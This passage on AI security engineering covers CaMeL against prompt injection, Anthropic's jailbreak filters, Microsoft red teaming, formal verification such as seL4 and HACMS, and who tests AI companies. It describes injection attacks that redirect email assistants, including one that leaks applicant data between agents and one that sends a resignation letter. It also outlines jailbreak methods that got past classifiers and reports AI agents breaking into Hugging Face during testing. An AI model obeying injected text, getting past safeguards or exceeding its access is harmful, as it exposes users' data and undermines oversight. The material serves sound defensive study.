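The program that runs the plan guards against this by labelling the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the labels as recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, so the address that the second model found in the email gets the same label as the email.

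Before each action, the program checks the labels against a set of rules. It may always fetch mail, but it may send mail without asking only to recipients the user already trusts. If the address is unfamiliar, the program can ask the user to approve it, and the user would then see a stranger's address instead of Bob's.

Unlike the earlier rule about existing contacts, these rules can also depend on what is in the message. A rule might let the assistant send a private document only to people listed as readers on the document's label. CaMeL can't ensure that the email is truthful, though. If the plan had copied the meeting time from the email, an attacker could have made Bob arrive an hour late.

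Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023. He admits that until he read the CaMeL paper, he hadn't noticed that an attacker could substitute the address. The paper added the labels and rules to deal with this.

#### How well CaMeL works

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks with planted injections. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), only two injections were scored as successful. In one, the user had told the assistant to follow a document's instructions, a case the designers had excluded from their threat model. In the other, the assistant quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the automatic scorer wrongly counted this as a successful attack.

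*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports independent tests. With CaMeL's rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an assistant running on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the assistant became far less useful. The paper proposes a rival design, which could bias the comparison, but the result suggests that separating the two models stops only some attacks and that much of the protection depends on rules that somebody has to write.

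Some tasks don't fit the design. If the user says "do whatever my manager asks in this email", the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of such designs, which can't handle tasks where untrusted data specifies the actions. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because its plan doesn't depend on the data, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Five of them had helped design CaMeL, but anyone can check this reason. They added that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

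CaMeL's designers also concede that users have to maintain the rules and may start approving everything if the program asks too often. Willison, with two decades in application security, says he has trouble thinking through such rules himself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python is hard to analyse reliably and recommends a language made for the purpose.

In October 2026 Shumailov and four other researchers found a more serious gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), they connected three assistants, each of which used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. A malicious entry in the database couldn't change the first assistant's plan or the coordinator's. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging assistant. That assistant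 treated the whole request as the user's own words and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between assistants separately. On a larger set of tests, they found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant used it individually, and 0.0% with the fix. An attack aimed at the original design's weak point had worked, though anyone who saw only the 0.2% would probably have thought that design safe. The fix made the assistants less useful, but the loss was modest with the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

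### Filters for a user nobody can trust

CaMeL relies on the user's request being honest, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses trained filters to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers were most concerned about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon involves many steps.

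Their method starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. The model may explain school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the researchers train two filters on them. One filter checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

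Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3,242. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

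The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which makes this result less impressive. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without filters. But the best evidence of security came from the contest, where contestants had attacked only the prototype, which was too restrictive to use.

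The contest also exposed weaknesses outside the filters. The most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grading, for example by getting long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after a filter had flagged the answer.

#### What later testing found

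A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that red-teamers had broken an updated system of the same design. They found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, after what they reported as an average of 27 hours' work.

One kind of attack hid a request by scattering it through harmless material. The other got the model to disguise its answer so that it seemed innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question. The original designers had foreseen something like the second kind and had trained the input filter to block attempts to set up coded replies, but red-teamers got past it. These jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two of them to a test of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to 49%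 with one and 32% with the other.

Anthropic responded by replacing the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. The new filter was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the final version checks every conversation with a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal signals and needs very little compute. The probe sends roughly the most suspicious 5.5% of conversations to a larger filter, and the system combines both scores.

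Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if it got more than five of the eight questions answered in sufficient detail.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated version of the original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
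| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the original design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the final one would add less than 1%. The paper's main comparison shows refusals falling from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the updated version of the original design had already reached 0.073%, so the final design's own improvement is smaller.

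The evidence on security is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as vulnerable as the original design, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers in the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak in the system that used a small filter followed by a larger one. Outside experts then found some universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

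### Microsoft's cycles of attack and repair

Anthropic's filters improved through repeated attack and repair, which Ranum would probably have called "penetrate and patch". Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend such "break-fix cycles" after more than 80 operations at Microsoft, which covered over 100 AI products by October 2024. Microsoft used them to make its Phi-3 language models safer. The team argues that, without guarantees for AI models, the practical goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. (Whether a guarantee is possible even in principle is a separate question.)

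The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when similar requests appeared in an image. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses, some of them outside the model. Microsoft wrote a tool, PyRIT, to automate attacks at scale, but the team still relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine.

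Two of the report's conclusions concern design rather than repair. The first is that builders should assume a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it has been given. CaMeL is built on a similar assumption. The second comes from the video service with the outdated component. The service's builders updated the component and also moved it to an isolated environment where it could no longer reach the internal network, so the next flaw in it should do less damage even if defenders don't find it before attackers do.

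### Which ideas came from attackers

Anthropic's decision to have its filter read questions and answers together is the clearest case of a design that came from an attack. The designers had anticipated the danger, but they changed the architecture only after red-teamers showed that the first solution didn't work. This supports the claim that defences need to be tested by attack. It gives less support to the claim that attackers make better builders, because most of the attackers were outside contestants and Anthropic's own staff designed the new filter.

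Other features of the filters have different origins. The team added the small first filter and later the probe to save money, and the constitution makes it easy to change what the system forbids. Combining the probe with a larger filter also made the system more secure, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary filters. This gain follows from the arithmetic of independent layers, though the team measured it using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming.

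CaMeL's history is more mixed. *CaMeLoT* traces its labels to research on information flow from the 1970s and 1980s, and Honeywell added similar labels to Multics. The designers chose Python because language models already write it well. Willison, the programmer who contributed the idea of using two models, saw that prompt injection resembled SQL injection. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier presented the result as security engineering. A good builder who had never broken an AI model could have come up with most of these ideas.

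The attackers' experience probably mattered in two ways. After years of breaking trained defences, they had good reason not to rely on another one, although *The Attacker Moves Second* came out months after CaMeL and so can't have inspired it. They also worked on the team that noticed the substituted address, which Willison had missed for two years despite his long experience in security. Kern or another colleague may have spotted it, but Carlini's job had been to ask what an attacker could still do with a design that already looked safe.

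## Can any system be made unbreakable?

People who call a system unbreakable may mean that someone has proved it secure under stated assumptions, that breaking it would take more resources than any attacker has, or only that nobody has broken it yet.

The one-time pad is the usual example of an encryption method proven unbreakable. The sender combines the bits of a message with a random secret key of the same length, using the ⊕ operation described earlier. Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for "attack" and 0 for "wait", and an eavesdropper sees a 0. If the key was 0, the message was "wait", and if the key was 1, it was "attack". Both keys were equally likely, so the eavesdropper has learned nothing about the message. The same argument works for every bit of a longer message, and a faster computer doesn't help.

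The proof assumes that nobody uses the key twice. If someone does, the key cancels out, as in differential cryptanalysis, and the eavesdropper learns how the two messages differ. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages. The proof covers only secrecy, so an attacker can still flip the bit in transit and change "wait" to "attack" without being able to read either message.

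AES is secure in the second sense. With a 128-bit key, a billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion years, on average, to find the right one. But nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and the cost of trying every key can fall, as it did for DES, which was once too expensive to break that way.

The weakest claim about a system's security is that nobody has broken it yet. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complains that the public saw only a "highlight reel" and doesn't know how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. That is a good reason for caution about the model, but OpenBSD still had the bug, however many false alarms the model raised elsewhere.

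### Oracle's "Unbreakable" database

In November 2001 the software company Oracle began advertising its Oracle9i products as "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002) reported that the British researcher David Litchfield revealed a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server the next month, and had found at least seven more flaws that were awaiting fixes. Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002) reported that he published a set of them in February, with a paper that began by saying that "Oracle9i is breakable".

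In March, CERT/CC (2002), an American centre that collects vulnerability reports, listed 19 flaws in Oracle's products. Eight were insecure default settings, including well-known default passwords.

Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, said the slogan referred to 14 independent security evaluations that the database server had passed. An evaluation, like a proof, checks a particular product against particular requirements. It offers no assurance about a different product, such as the application server, or about requirements that nobody wrote down. Litchfield accepted her explanation, but Schneier rejected it, telling The Register that the word "unbreakable" has a meaning in English and that Oracle was lying. He was right that customers wouldn't read "Can't break in" as a reference to security evaluations.

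Chapman reports in *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise* that by 2003 Davidson had conceded that absolute security was impossible. Davidson also said that scans of Oracle's network rose from 2,000 to 30,000 a week after the campaign began, so the slogan seems to have attracted attackers.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof about a working operating system is of seL4, a *microkernel*, the small part of an operating system that needs full control of the machine. seL4 follows the same idea as the security kernels of the 1970s, but its builders managed to finish the proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing its roughly 10,000 lines of C took two person-years, and that proving the code correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof.

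This is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The builders specified how the kernel should respond to any request, then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, which rules out buffer overflows and many other errors. They also proved from the specification that a program running on the kernel can't change data without permission or acquire permissions that the system's configuration doesn't give it. For some processors, a further proof covers the translation from C into machine code. Software checks the 480,000 lines of proof, so nobody has to rely on a human reader to check them.

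The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the following:

- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The proof of secrecy also does not cover *timing channels*, through which information about one program can reach another by way of how long operations take. The project admits that its hardware model omits some of the ways information can leak.

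An attacker could exploit any of these gaps. But someone checking seL4 can concentrate on about 1,500 lines of code and a short list of claims about hardware, which is far less work than searching an ordinary operating system.

### Six weeks with the source code

In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether software built with formal methods could keep professional attackers out of vehicles. The programme's aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

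The red team received the source code and design documents and had six weeks for each assessment. It began with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The builders then replaced the software in stages.

| Stage | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Source code and documents | Took control of the quadcopter in flight; compromised the helicopter within an hour |
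| After phase 1, quadcopter | The same, for attacks by radio | No break-in |
| After phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera software | Destroyed the camera software on the quadcopter, but couldn't disrupt the flight of either aircraft |

(The one-hour figure comes from Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*; the rest is from Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme.)

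By the end of phase 1, the builders had proved that the quadcopter's software never misuses memory, discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. In phase 2, they added seL4 to keep the flight-critical software apart from an ordinary Linux system running the camera. They expected the Linux system to have flaws, so they let the red team start inside it.

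In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight.

The red team's failures are stronger evidence than usual because it had beaten the original vehicles with the same time and documents. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter didn't even encrypt its radio messages, and fixing that would have helped without any mathematics. The phase 2 test is better evidence that proof helped, because encryption couldn't have stopped an attacker who was already inside the computer.

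The builders also left a good deal out of their proofs. They assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers couldn't touch the aircraft, although the later tests did include a malicious USB device. Nobody can stop an attacker from jamming the radio. An aircraft obeys any command from an authorised user, even one to crash, so an attacker who steals a user's identity can destroy it. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified too. Nobody proved that the vehicle as a whole was secure.

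Some descriptions of HACMS left these limits out. At a 2017 briefing, Darren Cofer, one of the builders, said they had proofs that their systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). Air & Space Forces Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable". The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, described the vehicles only as resilient against "most forms of attack".

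### What a red team adds to a proof

A proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of, but it applies to a mathematical description of the machine. A red team attacks the machine itself, so it can discover that the description is wrong.

Ordinary testing found bugs in CompCert, a compiler whose author had proved that it translates programs correctly. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr's group tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. The proof was sound, but it had assumed that both were correct. In the part that the proof did cover, the researchers spent about six years of processor time and found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

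The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the builders of the email assistant prove that it writes only to existing contacts. A red team might notice that the mail program adds anyone the user has ever answered to the contact list, so a stranger needs only one polite reply to become a contact. The proof is still correct, but the specification doesn't match what the owner wanted. A person has to notice the mismatch, because the proof checker only checks the assistant against the specification.

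*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the attacks in HACMS were partly meant to uncover assumptions the builders had missed. So even verified systems need attackers to test them, but the attackers can skip most of the code and work on the list of assumptions.

### What a thousand failed attacks prove

Most systems have no such proof, so their owners have to judge them by how often attacks fail. Suppose a red team sends 1,000 malicious emails to the assistant and none works. If each has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The red team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because after *n* failures and no successes the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

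A rate of 0.3% sounds safe, but attackers can try more than once. With a rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%.

| Success rate per try | Chance that 1,000 test attacks all fail | Attacker's chance in 200 tries | Attacker's chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 63% | 99% |

So a system can withstand all 1,000 test attacks and still be likely to fall to the next attacker who tries 1,000 times. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 200 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 60,000 failed attacks in a row.

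Even these figures assume that real attacks are like the test attacks and each try is independent. A thousand versions of one idea may be little better than a single try, because whatever stops one of them will probably stop them all. Attackers also learn. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and gains 0.01 percentage points after each failure, reaching about 2% by the end. The chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries is 89%, compared with 18% if the attacker learns nothing. An attacker who has found an exploit can also use it again, so the next try may be almost certain to succeed.

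OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker of this kind, built to test Atlas, a web browser in which an AI model can click and type for the user. The attacker, itself an AI model, tries an injection on a simulated copy of the browser's model, reads how the copy reasoned and what it did, then revises the injection and tries again. In one case it planted an email that made the model send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The rule of three is of very little use in judging the risk from an attacker like this, because most of its failed attempts can happen in private.

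### AI models have no complete specification

Nobody can prove that a program is correct without first writing down what correct means. Doing this for seL4 was hard. It would be harder for a language model, because someone would have to specify the right response to any text in any language, including which requests are harmful and which only look harmful.

Researchers can still prove narrower things. A *certified* image classifier comes with a guarantee that no alteration below a stated size will change its answer for a given photograph. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) said that the success of this approach on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had surprised him more than any other result. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations, and the classifier's original answer may be wrong.

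The field had started from a low standard. In the 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared the attack success rates that different specialists accept, and credited the comparison to the computer scientist David Evans.

| Field | Acceptable success rate | Broken if attacks succeed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
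| Computer systems | 2⁻³², about one in four billion | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or half | 2⁰, or always |

A cryptographer would therefore abandon a cipher because an attacker's negligible chance of success had doubled, while a machine-learning researcher might publish a defence that failed half the time. The numbers are rough and partly a joke, and they describe the field as it was in 2019. Red-teamers found one serious flaw in Anthropic's later filters in 198,000 attempts, a rate of about 2⁻¹⁸. The filters would still count as broken by the standard for computer systems, though a red-teamer's attempt isn't really comparable with a random guess at a key.

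### Why no filter can be perfect

Some limits on filters follow from logic. Suppose a filter could read any program an AI model writes and always decide correctly whether running it would do harm. Someone could then write a program that runs the filter on its own code, does harm if the filter classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the filter classifies it as harmful. The filter is wrong either way, so no perfect filter of this kind can exist.

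A second limit is that a filter usually has to use much less compute than the model it protects. Cryptographers can design puzzles that take a known amount of work to solve, so in principle a user could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough compute to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter couldn't distinguish it from a puzzle with a harmless request inside.

In both cases the filter could refuse whatever it can't analyze. It would then be safe, but it would also refuse many harmless programs and puzzles (over-refusal). So these arguments show that a filter can't stop every harmful request while letting every harmless one through. They don't show how often real attackers will get past it, and a filter that stops most of them may be worth having.

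### Two warnings about prompt injection

In December 2025 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and a leading AI company both said that prompt injection may never go away. An NCSC technical director who publishes as David C objects to the popular comparison with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

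Like Ranum, he distrusts blocklists, and he also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Oracle's customers could have used similar advice.

Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to find attacks before outsiders do and to keep making them harder to carry out, which is security in the second sense. OpenAI had just trained the browser's model against the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but it didn't publish the attacks' success rates before and after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes helped.

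Neither statement is a proof. David C was writing about current language models, and somebody may invent one that reliably separates instructions from data. The contest results and broken defences described earlier are good reasons not to build systems as though such a model already existed.

### Guarantees around the model

People who still want guarantees argue, with good reason, that testing can't establish the very low failure rates needed when a single failure could be catastrophic. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tries would take about three million tests without a failure, and the result would hold only for attacks like those tested.

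The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's actions will never cause certain kinds of harm. This requires a mathematical description of the world in which the system acts and a precise definition of harm. seL4's builders had to describe only a processor and its memory, and they still left out timing. A description of the people who might read a model's answers, and what they might do next, would leave out far more.

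It is much easier to prove something about the software around the model. The builders of the helicopter assumed that an attacker would take over the camera software, so they made sure it could do little harm rather than trying to make it trustworthy. CaMeL applies the same idea to AI assistants. David C likewise recommends using ordinary code to limit what a model can do. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model that reads text from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the email assistant couldn't search the user's private mail while reading a stranger's message, because the stranger couldn't search it either.

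The model is just as easy to fool with these limits in place. An attacker with a 0.5% chance per email still has a 63% chance of fooling it at least once in 200 emails. But if the assistant can only draft replies for the user to approve, a successful attack produces a strange draft instead of sending the attacker the user's private messages. The drawback is that the assistant can do less on its own.

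Containment works when the harm comes from an action that other software can block. It does little against a jailbreak, where the harm may be in the answer itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states a similar limit for the helicopter's design, which can guarantee only what the separation between components can enforce. Where neither proof nor containment is available, the owner has to rely on filters and monitoring and accept some remaining risk. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

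## Should the same people attack and defend?

An owner who can't prove a system secure has to rely on testing and choose who does it. The builders of the email assistant could attack it themselves, hire a separate red team that works in secret and reports at the end, or have red and blue teams work side by side as a purple team.

### Separate, purple and self-testing teams

A separate red team has no stake in the design and doesn't share the builders' reasons for thinking it safe. If the blue team doesn't know when the attack is coming, the exercise also shows whether anyone would notice a real one. But outsiders may spend days learning what the builders could have told them in an hour, and the defenders learn little until the report arrives.

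Purple teams learn much faster. Suppose the red team tries ten ways of getting the assistant to forward private mail, and the blue team notices four. When the teams work separately, the blue team reads about the other six attacks some weeks later, changes its alarms, and finds out at the next exercise whether the changes work. In a purple exercise, the red team can repeat each missed attack the same afternoon until an alarm goes off. But the defenders expect an attack, so nobody learns whether they would notice one when they didn't. They may also fit their alarms too closely to those ten attacks, a habit Ranum called enumerating badness.

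Builders who test their own work know the design best. They know which parts they wrote in a hurry, and they can start before there is anything to show an outsider. But the misunderstanding that caused a flaw also hides it from them. For example, a programmer who has never heard that an attacker can record a deposit request and resend it won't test for that.

An owner might want both the builder and an outsider to test a program. Suppose the program has ten flaws, three that are slips and seven that come from misunderstandings. The builder finds all the slips and none of the rest. An outsider has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, so finds five on average. Together they find 3 + 7 × 0.5 = 6.5 on average, more than either would alone.

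Purple teaming is popular, but there seems to be no controlled experiment that compares it with separate teams given the same hours. The evidence on how well authors attack their own work is mostly indirect. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 AI defences, most of which had done well in their own authors' tests, but the outsiders were attack specialists, so skill explains some of the difference in results. A fair comparison would give authors and equally skilled outsiders the same time to attack the same program. The organisers of the programming contests could arrange this quite cheaply by also paying teams to attack their own entries.

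### The NSA's two missions

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign communications and also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. These missions conflict when its staff find a vulnerability in widely used software. If they tell the manufacturer, it can fix the software in American banks and hospitals, but the agency's foreign targets will get the fix too. If they keep quiet, they can use the vulnerability to spy, but the software's users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

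In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance, a review group that President Obama had appointed proposed moving the defensive mission into a separate agency. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, argued that people who have found a way into a system may resist a patch that shuts them out. The group also thought that defence tends to lose out when it shares a bureaucracy with spying, because senior managers can see the intelligence that successful spying produces but usually see no result from successful defence.

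The split never took place. In 2016 the agency instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates, hoping that closer cooperation would help both. The argument for purple teams is much the same. In 2019 the agency partly changed course by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate to give defence its own organisation within the agency.

The review group also wanted officials from across the government to decide what to do with each vulnerability, with a strong presumption in favour of fixing it. The government has a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its rules in 2017. Representatives of several departments weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the harm it could cause if someone else used it.

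That harm depends partly on how often other people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of a secret stockpile in a year. Using different data, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is

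1 − 0.943⁵ = 25%

on the first estimate, and 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% at the low end of the second.

Neither estimate covers theft, which caused the agency's best-known failure. The agency had reportedly used a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit in April. In May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix.

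A separate defensive agency might not have prevented this, because the people who found the flaw would have had little reason to tell the agency. It would probably be better for attackers and defenders to share what they know, and for someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the flaw secret to decide whether to disclose it.

### Who tests an AI company's models?

AI companies also have to decide who may see a weakness and who may act on it.

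| Testers | Access | Independence | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Usually the most, including unreleased models | Low, since the company employs them | Only as much as managers give them |
| Contracted testers | Whatever the contract allows | The company chooses them and can decline to invite them back | Usually none |
| Government institutes | Depends on what companies agree to share | They don't need the company's money, but do need its cooperation | None under a purely voluntary agreement |
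| Open competitions | Usually the finished product or a prototype | Contestants owe the company little, but it often sets the target and the rules | None |

There is a strong case for companies to look beyond their own staff to find flaws. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI was far behind software security in how outsiders report flaws. They proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way of passing reports to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. A workshop the year before had reached similar conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at the workshop that companies write their own tests and then "grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening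 AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

A review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows what outsiders can add. Anthropic had concluded that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the tests meant to measure this had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The staff may well have been right, but the sample was small and they were judging their own employer's product.

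Independence is of limited use without access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs can't establish why it behaves as it does. But companies have reasons to refuse more access, since testers may want details of the model that a rival would pay for. Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance could train the model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem".

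Government institutes seemed to offer a way around this problem. In August 2024, FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that both companies would give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. But *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that an earlier voluntary pledge to the British institute had produced mixed results, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any models with it before release. The next summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival has the skill and a strong motive to look hard for flaws, but OpenAI says each company tested only models the other had already released, so the results came too late to delay a release.

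In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that companies' exercises differed widely in their purpose, in who did the attacking and in what happened to the results. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. This criticism doesn't apply to the exercise in which red-teamers broke Anthropic's filters, because the company redesigned the filters as a result, but it does apply to any test whose result couldn't have changed the product or its release date, however skilled the testers were.

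Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Evaluators therefore want to watch how a company trains and uses its models, instead of visiting briefly before a release.

### The pledges of September 2026

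In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

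In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), then committed his company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but not findings it merely disliked (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

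Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is too favorable to the AI companies, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't make them leave.

Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior staff, control over their own reports, protection from retaliation, and no "other significant commercial business" with the company they examine. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that included outside evaluation but, as Reuters notes, didn't specify how the evaluation should work.

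#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. This seems hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on commercial ties.

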